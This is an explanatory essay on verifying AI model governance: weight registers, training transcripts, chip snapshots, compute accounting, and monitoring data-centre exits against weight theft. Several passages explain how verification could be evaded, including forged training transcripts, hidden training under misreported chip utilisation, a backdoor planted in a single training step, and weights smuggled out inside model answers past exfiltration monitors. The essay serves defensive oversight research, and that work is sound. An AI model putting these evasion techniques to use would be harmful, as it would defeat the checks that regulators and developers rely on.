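The European code's internal registry would record each model's location and copies. The lapsed American order covered who held the model. McKernon and colleagues' registry includes the model's identity and part of its status. None of the three appears to include a hash.

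The parent field is harder to fill in than it looks, because many models get part of their behaviour from other models, for instance when developers train them on another model's answers. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found that 498 had a model card, a description that developers publish alongside a model, but that the cards rarely disclosed these influences in any standard way. They call the result hidden heritage and propose a new card that starts with where a model came from. A legal register could require the same information, but it would have to separate the model whose weights a developer started from, usually only one, from the models whose answers went into the training data, which may number in the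 dozens.

Suppose that an invented company, Northlight, has trained a model called Heron. It has a trillion weights at two bytes each, so the file is 2 terabytes. Over the following months the register might develop like this (with hashes cut to four characters):

| Month | Event | Hash of the file | Same as before? | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Northlight finishes training | 7c41 | – | Entry 1, two copies on its own site |
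| April | It sends a copy to a cloud company | 7c41 | Yes | Entry 1, third copy, new holder |
| May | The cloud company repackages its copy | e20a | No | Entry 1, unchanged |
| June | Northlight fine-tunes Heron for legal work | b90e | No | Entry 2, parent 1 |
| July | It compresses the legal version | 15da | No | Entry 3, parent 2 |
| December | It retires the original | – | – | Entry 1 retired, entries 2 and 3 still in use |

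Only the plain copy made in April keeps the same hash. In May the cloud company splits the file into pieces that suit its servers, which is a routine step. The model is unchanged, but the hash of the new package is completely different. Encrypting the file has the same effect. The hash field therefore specifies a standard format. If the law fixes the order of the weights and the way to write each number, anyone can unpack and decrypt the cloud company's version, put it in that format and get 7c41 again.

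A standard format doesn't help in June, because fine-tuning changes the weights. If Northlight had trained a small add-on file and left the original alone, the original would still match and only the add-on would need a new entry. Because Northlight produced a complete new set of weights instead, an inspector has only Northlight's claim that Heron is the parent. To confirm it, the inspector would have to repeat some of the training using a record of the run, called a training transcript.

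Compression also changes the hash, but it is easier to check. Rounding usually follows a fixed recipe, so the same weights and settings produce the same file. If Northlight declares the recipe and any sample data and random numbers used, the inspector can apply the recipe to Entry 2 and check whether the resulting file's hash is 15da. If it is, the inspector knows for certain that Entry 3 came from Entry 2.

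In December Northlight erases its own two copies and the cloud company erases the third. The regulator could borrow the destruction certificate from the draft treaty and require one for each drive. The three certificates would account only for the listed copies, and Entries 2 and 3, which have most of Heron's abilities, would remain in service. If Northlight retired Heron because it turned out to be good at designing pathogens, the regulator would use the parent field to find its descendants, as a medicine maker uses a batch number to decide which packs to recall. The regulator might also want one copy of Heron preserved under seal, because the descendants may be hard to investigate later without the original.

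The register would also need a rule on what counts as a copy. A company that serves a popular model loads it into the memory of hundreds or thousands of machines, and the number changes by the hour, so listing each of these copies would be pointless. A sensible rule would have the register list each copy on permanent storage and, for copies in memory, record which machines can decrypt the weights.

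If somebody fine-tunes Heron without declaring it, an inspector who later finds the file will get a hash that matches no entry in the register. The file could be a stolen and altered copy of Heron, a forgotten checkpoint or another company's model. The inspector can't tell which from the register and has to rely on a watermark or some other trait that survives fine-tuning.

### Two names for one model, and a model without a release

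Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both from 2026, are one model under two names. A register of products would probably list them twice, so an official adding up frontier models would count one too many. A register of weights would list them once, with one hash and both names in the identity field, provided that the underlying files are identical. If the files differed by even a single fine-tuning step, they would be two entries with a common parent.

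The names may still matter to the regulator. If a company offers the same weights to different customers on different terms, a licence may allow a customer to use one version and not the other. The entry should therefore also record which safeguards and access rules go with each name. A thief who takes the file gets the weights without the filters around them, and so could obtain the restricted version by stealing the ordinary one. Every holder of a shared set of weights therefore needs the security that the more sensitive product calls for.

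Registers tied to release can also miss models that a developer keeps in-house. OpenAI has not released GPT-6.1 Astra but is reportedly keeping it for further training. Under McKernon and colleagues' proposal, OpenAI wouldn't have to register it until shortly before deployment. California's report on a new model is also due at release, although the summaries of internal risk that the state requires might cover Astra. The European duty to notify depends on the amount of computing used in training, but the AI Act applies to models placed on the European market, and OpenAI may never place a shelved model there. The draft treaty would require a report before training began, if it allowed training on that scale at all.

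For tracing, the shelved version should be entered in the register when its training ends, with a status showing that the weights still exist. Further training would produce a series of checkpoints, each with a new hash and a recorded line of descent from the shelved version. If OpenAI eventually released one of them under another name, the regulator could use the earlier entry to see that it descended from a model the company had held back, and ask what had changed.

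### A list worth stealing

A complete register would show a thief which companies hold a model, and in which buildings and on which devices, so the thief could work out which holder is likely to be least careful. If a government collects these registers from every developer, a thief could get them all in one break-in. Governments have lost comparable records before. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had taken background-check files on 21.5 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances.

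The existing proposals protect this information in very different ways. McKernon and colleagues want their registry to be "pragmatically confidential and secure", and Krawec would have companies submit hardware lists privately, as countries do with their declarations to the IAEA. The European code leaves the list of devices with each company, so there is no central collection to steal, but also none that a regulator could search for odd patterns.

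Scher and colleagues require the inspectorate to protect commercial and state secrets, but their Article X also requires it to pass everything it receives, including the registers, to the United States and China. It "does not filter or withhold information" from either, so that two countries that distrust each other can reach their own conclusions. Read literally, the clause could extend to the checkpoints that developers hand over, which would give each country the other's models and contradict the promise in Article XIII to protect secrets. A real treaty would have to explicitly exclude model weights from the exchange.

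Keeping the sensitive fields out of the regulator's hands reduces the risk. A developer could write out each full entry, add a long random number, and give the regulator only the hash of the two together, along with the model's identity and status. The regulator can't read the location from that hash. When an inspector later asks to see an entry, the developer reveals it with its random number, and the inspector recomputes the hash to confirm that nobody has changed the entry. Without the random number, a thief who had the list of hashes could find a model's location by trying every plausible site, since a company may have only 30. Arms-control researchers have suggested similar sealed declarations for nuclear warheads.

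The hashes of the weights also need some protection, because a public register of them would let a criminal selling stolen weights easily prove to buyers that the weights are genuine.

Sealed entries still allow spot checks. If a developer has 200 entries and ten are false, an inspector must open about 41 at random for a 90% chance of finding at least one false entry, according to the IAEA's sampling formula. The developer can't correct the false entries after learning which ones the inspector has picked. But spot checks cover only listed entries, so they would miss a secret copy that the developer left off the register.

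## Logs of the training run and how to check them

If a developer leaves a model off the register, a log of what the chips did gives the verifier another chance to find it. This works only if the log is true and accounts for nearly all of the chips' time.

### A list of jobs and a full transcript

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two records that a data centre could keep. The simpler one is a list of jobs, in which the operator notes whether each job trained or ran a model, which model and project it was for, and how large it was. Ideally the list covers all chip use at the site.

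Such a list reveals few secrets, but it doesn't prove much. An operator can hide a large training run by entering it as a dozen small jobs under different names, because the verifier can't tell from the list that they belong together.

The more demanding record is a training transcript, which contains everything needed to repeat the run: the training data in the order the model received it, the code, the settings, the random seed (a number that determines all the computer's "random" choices) and the checkpoints saved during training. A verifier can rerun training from one checkpoint on the recorded data and check whether it produces the next checkpoint. The verifier can also use the transcript to check whatever the licence limits, such as the total computing, the kinds of data or the share of reinforcement learning.

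In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU's AI Act, the revoked American order and the voluntary British approach all lacked an independent technical way to check the computing that developers report.

### Snapshots from the chips

A developer could fabricate a transcript of a harmless run that never happened and use the chips for something else. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes tying transcripts to physical chips by having the chips record traces of their work.

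A large model doesn't fit into one chip's memory, so each chip holds a slice of the weights and updates it at every training step. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) interrupts the work at random moments, copies the slice to ordinary storage and computes its hash. The firmware then either keeps the hash in memory that only it can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew when the next snapshot was due could load harmless weights just beforehand.

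Later, an inspector picks some chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes. For each hash, the developer has to produce the matching slice of weights and the transcript of a run that leads to it. A slice contains millions or billions of numbers, so a different run is extremely unlikely to produce the same slice by chance. If the developer can't account for a hash this way, the chip was used for something undeclared.

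The number of chips to inspect follows from much the same reasoning as the number of cans in a plutonium store. Suppose that a developer owns 100,000 H100 chips and secretly spends 30 days on a run of 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the size of Google's PaLM model from 2022. At Shavit's rounded speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the run needs about 990 chips, or 0.99% of the stock. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that a chip has taken at least one during the run is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. A randomly chosen chip therefore exposes the run with a probability of 0.0099 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0094, and for a 90% chance of catching it the inspectors need

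n = ln(1 − 0.9) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0094) ≈ 244 chips a month

or about 3,000 a year. (If the law bans only runs above a certain size, snapshots from before the run crosses that line prove nothing. Shavit therefore promises to catch only runs of at least twice the limit.)

He also estimates that to catch a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world, among ten million chips each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the roughly 280 active IAEA inspectors in 2021. Smaller runs are much harder to catch. For a run the size of GPT-3, from 2020, they would have to examine about 2.4 million out of ten million H100s a year.

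Snapshots also slow training. If each of 10,000 chips takes a snapshot every ten days, there are 1,000 snapshots a day, and the other chips may have to wait during each one. If each pause lasts a second, the run loses about 1.2% of its time. That may be tolerable, since Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one.

The bigger problem is that the scheme could not cover every chip. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the security features that the scheme needs. The same chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and the firmware cannot easily recognise training. Shavit concludes that some chips would have to be exempt for now, so the verifier could vouch only for those the developer had opened to inspection. Two rival countries would also need to trust the company that writes the firmware.

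### Re-running a sample

The verifier would have to repeat the entire run to check a transcript completely. A government that did this for every run would need as much computing as all the developers together. Hengrui Jia and colleagues devised a method that needs less computing in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), originally so that the owner of a stolen model could prove who had trained it. The owner keeps checkpoints from the run. The verifier picks a few segments (stretches of training between neighbouring checkpoints), repeats only those and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

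If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k segments at random, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the segments are false and 300 are checked at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This chance hardly depends on the total number of segments, as long as there are many more than 300.

The share of the training that the verifier has to repeat depends on the total number of segments. It is 3% if the developer divided the run into 10,000 segments and 30% if there are only 1,000. More checkpoints therefore save the verifier computing, but the developer has to store them. At 12 bytes per weight, a resumable checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up 12 terabytes, and 10,000 of them take up 120 petabytes.

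Random checks are poor at finding a rare falsification. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 checks will find it 3% of the time, and one segment may be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a certain trigger brings out. *PoTS* (2025) describes a way to check single training steps for such cases. The auditor tests how the model's output layer reacts to small disturbances and compares the result with what the declared data and settings should produce. This could catch a backdoor at the step where the developer inserts it, but checking every step would take a third as long as the training run.

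Re-running, like spot checks of a register, tests only what the developer has declared. If a licensee secretly trains a second model on other chips, f is zero and re-running has no chance of detecting it. Snapshots can reveal the second model if it ran on chips that inspectors sample. Otherwise, the verifier has to notice that some of the chips' time is unaccounted for.

### Forged transcripts

Proof-of-learning was designed to stop outsiders who want to claim a model for less than it cost to train. A licensee who wants to deceive a regulator has advantages that outsiders lack, because it did the real training, knows every detail of it and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the run. Researchers soon found ways to fool even the original method, for instance with specially chosen starting weights or training data made to steer the model towards a known result.

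*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) prevents these two tricks by deriving the random seed from the data. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, then hashes all the results together with a short number it chooses. The resulting seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later changes a single comma, the whole order changes and the checkpoints no longer match. The developer therefore can't start from the finished weights and look for innocent data that would have produced them.

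The rule on starting weights also prevents a developer from presenting one long run as several short ones, each supposedly beginning where the previous one ended. Fine-tuning legitimately starts from an existing model, so its transcript would have to name that model's entry in the register.

Choi and colleagues also found a cheap test for invented checkpoints. Shortly after a language model has trained on a text, it predicts that text slightly better than similar texts it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. They measure it as

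M = average loss on unseen texts − loss on this text

where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts. In a genuine transcript, M is typically highest for each batch of data at the checkpoint that immediately follows it.

They tested this on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, which they trained for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. They also found the pattern in Pythia, a family of public models, more clearly in the version with a billion weights than in the smallest. Checkpoints made by blending two real ones didn't show it. When they spliced two different runs together, the weights jumped at the join and the later checkpoints showed no sign of memorizing the earlier data. Testing 1% of the texts was enough, and they estimated that such tests would add about 1.3% to the computing used for training.

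A verifier can't test the model's memory of texts that the developer has concealed. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to the data in one segment, the memory test didn't detect it. But the weights had changed more than usual in that segment, and re-running it exposed the addition. A developer who added a modest amount of data to a few segments, or made small direct edits to the weights, would probably escape detection. Choi and colleagues offer their tests as a first proposal and don't prove that the tests would catch every forger.

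The developer has to commit to a transcript before finding out which tests it will face, which gives the verifier an advantage. Shavit suggests keeping a secret collection of tests, much as the IAEA doesn't disclose all its methods. That may deter a developer with a lot to lose, even if no single test is foolproof.

Reinforcement learning remains a serious gap in these checks. The data from the model's attempts doesn't exist when the run starts, so the developer can't derive the seed from it. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to such training. A developer could log each attempt and its reward as they occur, and the verifier could then repeat the updates to the weights. But the verifier would also have to establish that the model made those attempts and that they weren't fabricated. The gap matters more now than in 2023 because reinforcement learning has become a much larger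 part of frontier training.

### Runs that repeat exactly

Even if everyone is honest, re-running the training usually gives slightly different weights, because computers round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it adds 4 to 1,000 twice, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two fours first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. In a cluster with thousands of chips, the order can depend on which chip finishes first, and the small differences grow over many steps.

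The verifier therefore has to accept a re-run that comes close enough to the declared result. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the declared and repeated checkpoints by the distance the weights moved during the segment, and accept the segment if the result is small. With a tight tolerance, the verifier will accuse honest developers, but loosening it leaves room for cheating, as measurement error does at a plutonium plant.

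Researchers have been trying to eliminate the differences between a training run and an auditor's re-run. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer calculates with extra precision and records its rounding decisions, so that an auditor with a different type of chip can round the same way. The re-runs matched, but the extra precision slowed training, and the trainer had to store many rounding decisions that the auditor never used. The method also didn't yet cover training spread over many machines, which is how developers train every frontier model.

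*OPEN-1B* (September 2026) comes closest to a working prototype. Its developers fixed the order of the additions on each chip, of the data batches across the cluster and of the messages between machines. As a result, anyone can replay any single step of the distributed run on one ordinary machine and get exactly the same bits. The verifier no longer needs to tolerate small differences, which a forger could exploit. The developers released the model with its training data, every checkpoint, the code and an auditing tool. One machine couldn't replay the whole run, so they propose that many independent auditors each certify some of the steps.

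A regulator would have two reservations about this example. Judging by its name, the model has about a billion weights, roughly a thousandth as many as Mistral Large 4. Everything about it is also public, which makes auditing much easier than it would be if a company were guarding its data and methods.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) puts more of the work on the trainer. The trainer records quick samples of the model's behaviour during the run, and the verifier occasionally demands a replay. The more replays the verifier demands, the more likely a bad run is to fail the check. Liu and Sharma tested the method on training runs at scales from 100 million to 2 billion and report little extra work for the trainer. The verifier can also ask whether particular data was included in the training set or left out, which would suit a licence that forbids, say, training on the genomes of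 dangerous viruses.

### Keeping the transcript secret

A training transcript contains the weights, the data and the code, so a verifier who receives one becomes another party that could leak the model. Scher and Thiergart think that, in some futures, governments might consider this information as sensitive as the locations of their nuclear weapons.

Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a set of chips that the developer and the verifier have both vetted and that has no outside connection. The developer initially gives the verifier only hashes of the training transcript. For a check, the developer loads the real files into the cluster, where a program confirms that they match the hashes, reruns some segments of the training and tests whether the run obeyed the rules. Only the verdict leaves the cluster. Checking a 3% sample of a month's training on 10,000 chips would take about 300 chips of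 the same type for a month.

A cluster that both the United States and China trust would be hard to build, because each would worry that the other had hidden something in the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest strict limits on how much information can leave, and resident staff who have little contact with the outside. They estimate that a mutually trusted data centre is one to six years away and might need new chips. A government checking a company on its own territory would find this easier, though the company might still worry about leaks. The cluster also has to reproduce the developer's training, which is difficult if the developer uses rare or proprietary hardware.

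Cryptographers hope to avoid sharing the files at all by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) sets out what a developer would publish for each run: sealed commitments to the data, the starting weights and the settings, a proof for every pass through the data, and a final proof tied to the finished weights. But in 2023 Choi and colleagues judged cryptographic proofs of a whole training run impractically slow.

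*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids much of the computation by not proving the training run itself. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how the model performs on them. The proof takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, and the auditor can check it in under half a second. This would stop a developer from passing off one checkpoint as another in a safety test, but it can't show what else the run produced.

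### The chip-hour balance

To look for undeclared work, the verifier compares the computing that a site could have done with the computing its operator has declared and shown. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud companies could use to calculate each customer's use:

computing = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful work. Under this proposal, cloud companies would report the totals twice a year to the American export control agency or to accredited auditors. They would also have to share information with each other, because a customer could split a large run among several of them.

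An H100 can do up to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. For 10,000 of them at 40% utilisation over 30 days, the formula gives

(9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (2.59 × 10⁶ seconds) × 10,000 ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

Now suppose that the operator can account for 95% of this. The other 5% is 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or the work of 500 chips for the whole month. That is five times as much as the MIRI draft treaty would allow for further training of an existing model. The gap doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because chips fail and jobs crash, but the verifier can't rule out a forbidden run of that size.

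The 40% figure is a weak point in this calculation. Each percentage point of utilisation corresponds to about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP at this site, more than twice the draft's limit, and utilisation varies a lot with the skill of the engineers. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute continued training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights, on Huawei's Ascend chips. The team reached 11.67% utilisation with the publicly available setup and 34.22% after improving the software. An operator who declared the lower figure but secretly achieved the higher one could finish a declared 30-day job in about ten days and use the other twenty for something else.

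Re-running part of the job would only show the verifier how fast the declared code runs, and the operator may have used faster code for the real work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore lists estimating the best utilisation a given job could reach on a given cluster as an open research problem.

Repeated work further complicates the check. During training, chips often recalculate some intermediate results because this takes less memory than storing them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips actually did 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the verifier accepts the difference as repeated work, an operator who found a way to avoid the repetition would have 0.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to spare, half the compute of the declared run.

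Inspectors could check some chips without this calculation. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, since text takes up little bandwidth, but the groups couldn't efficiently exchange the updates needed to train a large model together. Inspectors could confirm the wiring through visits and cameras, without reading any code. However, researchers keep finding ways to train over slower connections, which weakens this approach.

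For the remaining chips, the verifier would like a measurement that doesn't come from the operator, such as a chip's power use. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody was trying to fool them in those tests. He found no published study of how often power measurements alone raise false alarms. Scher and Thiergart think a government could disguise training as ordinary use by accepting a slowdown of perhaps 20%. To make such a disguise harder, they suggest that an inspector read the code once while sensors record the approved work. Later readings would be checked against that record, and the inspector would return if the work changed.

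*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published in November 2026, narrows the measurements to the electric current of a single Nvidia H200. Its recordings include training hidden within declared work for users, a deception that earlier tests left out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster and checking later that the declared work explains it.

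A meter inside the chip would be more direct. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them easy for a determined owner to manipulate. He cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and that it would take another four years before enough of them were in use.

### How soon a verifier could use these methods

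In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated how feasible each part of such a system was and how long it would take to develop:

| Part | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping training transcripts | High | Under 1 year |
| Random starting weights that a verifier can confirm | High | Under 1 year |
| Chip-hour balance | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Proof that a transcript is genuine | Medium | 1–3 years |
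| Re-running part of the work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Weight snapshots taken by chips | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Trusted data centre | Medium | 1–6 years |

These rough judgements, which assume strong political support, suggest that developers could start keeping transcripts well before anybody could check them securely. Requiring developers to keep transcripts early would be sensible, because verifiers can test old transcripts with new methods only if someone has kept them.

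Since then, researchers have made the most progress in repeating runs exactly, though only with small models. Ansari still counts cryptographic proof of training and on-chip metering among the least mature methods, and rival countries would need these most. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more hopeful about the long term, but expects that states could get around the technical checks until researchers solve the remaining problems.

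Giving inspectors more access can partly make up for technology that isn't ready. They could read the code that the chips are running, which is technically easy but exposes the developer's secrets. Most plans for international agreements rely on people at the site anyway. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors, four include cryptographic proof of training and three include re-running declared work.

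## Monitoring what leaves the data centre

Logs and chip-hour balances help a verifier find an undeclared model. Copying a declared model uses almost no computing, so the developer has to detect the copy as it leaves the data centre. At a nuclear plant, detectors at the gate fill gaps in the material accounts. For model weights, monitoring the exits has to be the main way to detect copying, and the register mainly helps to tell a lawful transfer from a theft.

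### Fewer doors and two keys

Exits are easier to guard if there are few of them. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, offer a draft design from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from frontier AI companies. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that RAND proposed for model weights in 2024. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, summarise the levels by the attackers that each one should stop:

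| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the same institutions |

At the top level, Thiergart and colleagues envision an operation comparable to one with 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion.

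Their design puts every machine that directly reads the weights in a "weight enclave" at a single site. The enclave belongs to a larger network with no outside connections. It runs only approved, signed programs, and nobody can write and run code there on the spot, so researchers must submit the code for a new experiment for testing first. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one of them must have passed the strictest level of vetting. The developer could enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. Two people with the strictest vetting must also be in the protected rooms at all times and escort anyone else who enters.

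The two-person rule helps quite a lot. Take again the company with 50 trusted employees, each with a 2% chance of being willing to steal. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them is willing. The chance that at least two are willing is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹ ≈ 26%

and those two would still have to find each other and get the same job approved.

Guards can also search people for storage devices at the door, but a memory card the size of a fingernail can now hold two terabytes. It is safer to make a smuggled drive useless by having the machines reject unapproved devices and keeping the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the AI chips. Current chips can't quite do this. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor to keep their memory separate, and that manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks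 on the chip. Better hardware would take years to develop, so the task force wants developers to start talking to chip makers now.

The draft describes what companies would need by 2028 or 2029, which is much more than they claim to do today. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it requires two people to authorise access to its model weights and limits outgoing traffic from the systems that hold them. It didn't publish the limit, so outsiders can't judge how long a theft would take. The draft's acknowledgements name security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the task force says they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

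### A gigabyte a day

A traffic limit makes use of the one real disadvantage that weights have for a thief, their size. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the underlying logic: if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over the network, whatever method they used. For a model of 1.05 TB, the size of Mistral Large 4 at one byte per weight, and a limit of 1 GB a day,

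1,050 GB ÷ 1 GB per day = 1,050 days

or nearly three years, by which time the model may not be worth much. The limit doesn't depend on anyone noticing the theft. For this reason Thiergart and colleagues want it built into hardware, as a last barrier if every alarm fails.

Cloud companies already limit network traffic in software. *SNAS* (2026) describes a system at the data company Snowflake in which a small program gives each packet an earliest departure time, calculated from its size and the permitted rate. This works well against a customer who sends too much, but it would be less reliable against an attacker who has taken over the machine running the program, so protecting model weights requires limiting traffic on a separate device.

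The limit also has to allow for the smallest useful version of the model. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work which found that a thief who can retrain the model afterwards could probably use a copy compressed to about one bit per weight. For this model that is 131 GB, which would take 131 days to steal at 1 GB a day. A developer that wanted the theft to take three years would have to set the limit at about 120 MB a day.

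Such limits may be tolerable for a laboratory that uses its model only internally. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing traffic by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and sending summaries instead of raw results. Their network has no public-facing part.

A commercial service doesn't have that option. Suppose that it sends 10 million answers a day at 2 kB each. The total is

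10⁷ × 2 kB = 20 GB a day

and 1,050 GB ÷ 20 GB per day ≈ 53 days. The one-bit version would take less than a week. Rinberg and colleagues mention providers that move hundreds of gigabytes a day, so 20 GB isn't an extreme case. A limit low enough to protect the weights would cut off paying customers, and a limit that lets the customers through leaves room for the model. A verifier who knows only how much data left can't clear a busy service.

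Compressing the answers before they cross the boundary would help somewhat. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that ordinary text compresses much better than weights do, so a developer could compress the answers and then lower the limit. The paper also outlines a stricter arrangement, in which the most capable model only answers short questions from a weaker model, which writes the full text for the customer. Some traffic still has to leave the data centre, and someone has to check what it contains.

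### Sending a model on purpose

A limit of 1 GB a day also stops the developer from sending its own model to a second data centre. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require any larger transfer between enclaves to travel on encrypted drives under physical protection.

Under the register, such a drive could be treated much as the IAEA treats a consignment of plutonium. Two people would approve the transfer, the sender would record the hash and the device, and the recipient would confirm the hash on arrival. This would show that the copy arrived, but someone could still have duplicated the drive in transit. Encryption covers that risk as long as the key travels separately and stays secret.

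This is manageable for a few transfers a year. But a company that serves a model from 30 data centres and updates it every month would need 360 shipments a year, and guards who see drives leave almost every day may stop checking the paperwork closely. The rule is even harder to follow for training spread over several sites, which normally exchange large updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under their rule. They mention one speculative alternative, in which the sites exchange a day's updates by courier. The draft leaves open whether encryption devices could protect a long-distance line well enough against a hostile state.

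### Checking that an answer is only an answer

An attacker who controls the server could try to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Rinberg and colleagues say that filters that look for strange text are easy to get around, and propose re-computing some of the answers instead.

A language model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers derived from a seed. Anyone who has the weights, the question and the seed can repeat the choice. So the company logs every question, answer and seed, and a separate, isolated server regenerates a random sample of the answers. If a logged answer contains tokens that the software wouldn't have picked with that seed, the security team investigates. The company must keep the sample secret, because an attacker who knew which answers it would check could hide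 data in the others.

Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the second server already has the complete answer and can test every token in one pass instead of writing them one after another. This kind of processing typically handles three to ten times as many tokens per second.

The rounding differences that complicate re-running a training run also affect answers. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model outputs. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) measured this on four open models with between 3 and 32 billion weights in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. Between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens came out differently, and between 41% and 87% of harmless answers contained at least one such token, so an alarm triggered by every mismatch would constantly raise false alarms.

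Rinberg and colleagues deal with this by estimating how likely each token is to come from ordinary rounding and flagging only the implausible ones. For one 30-billion-weight model, they calculate that an attacker trying to stay hidden could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity, which would make a theft take more than 200 times as long. The 53-day theft in the example above would take about 29 years.

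That figure needs qualifying, because Rinberg and colleagues left open how a company should combine the flags from many answers. The later study by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built the simplest possible alarm from the method, one that sounds at the first token in the most dangerous category. It went off on 98% to 100% of harmless streams of 250 answers and missed all of the easier attacks. The false alarms are largely a result of checking so many tokens. Rinberg and colleagues give their false-alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. Even at the lower rate, if it applies to each token, 250 answers of 500 tokens would produce about 12 false alarms.

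### Adding up weak evidence

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues designed an alarm that can run indefinitely. It starts with an evidence score of 1 and updates the score after each answer:

new score = old score × (1 + λ(A − q))

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. A mismatch is suspicious if the two leading tokens were far enough apart that rounding is an unlikely explanation. q is a cautious estimate of how often harmless answers contain such a mismatch, and λ determines how strongly the score reacts. With harmless traffic, A averages no more than q, so the score doesn't tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. The actual monitor averages seven such scores, each using a different definition of "suspicious". Allowing for errors in estimating q, the chance of any false alarm stays below 1%, however long the monitor runs.

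The guarantee holds only while the questions and equipment resemble those used to estimate q. A company that changed its software or attracted a different kind of customer would have to estimate q again.

In the easier test, the attacker didn't know the random numbers. The alarm caught all 1,000 simulated streams on each of the four models, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and never went off on harmless ones. In the harder test, the attacker knew the random numbers and could disguise the tampering as rounding. At the fastest leak tested, the alarm caught every stream on two models but only 1.7% on the third and none on the fourth. Slower leaks mostly went undetected within the 250 answers. Keeping the random numbers on a different machine from the weights might therefore help a developer a lot.

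The missed leaks were very slow, though. The fastest one that escaped completely carried about 0.03 bits per token. If the example service sends 5 billion tokens a day, that comes to

(5 × 10⁹) × 0.03 = 1.5 × 10⁸ bits

or 19 MB a day, and the 1.05 TB model would need about 150 years. Even the one-bit version would need 19. So the method looks quite good at protecting a large file, if these results carry over to frontier models, which are far bigger than the ones tested. It won't protect a password or an encryption key, which are small enough to get out anyway.

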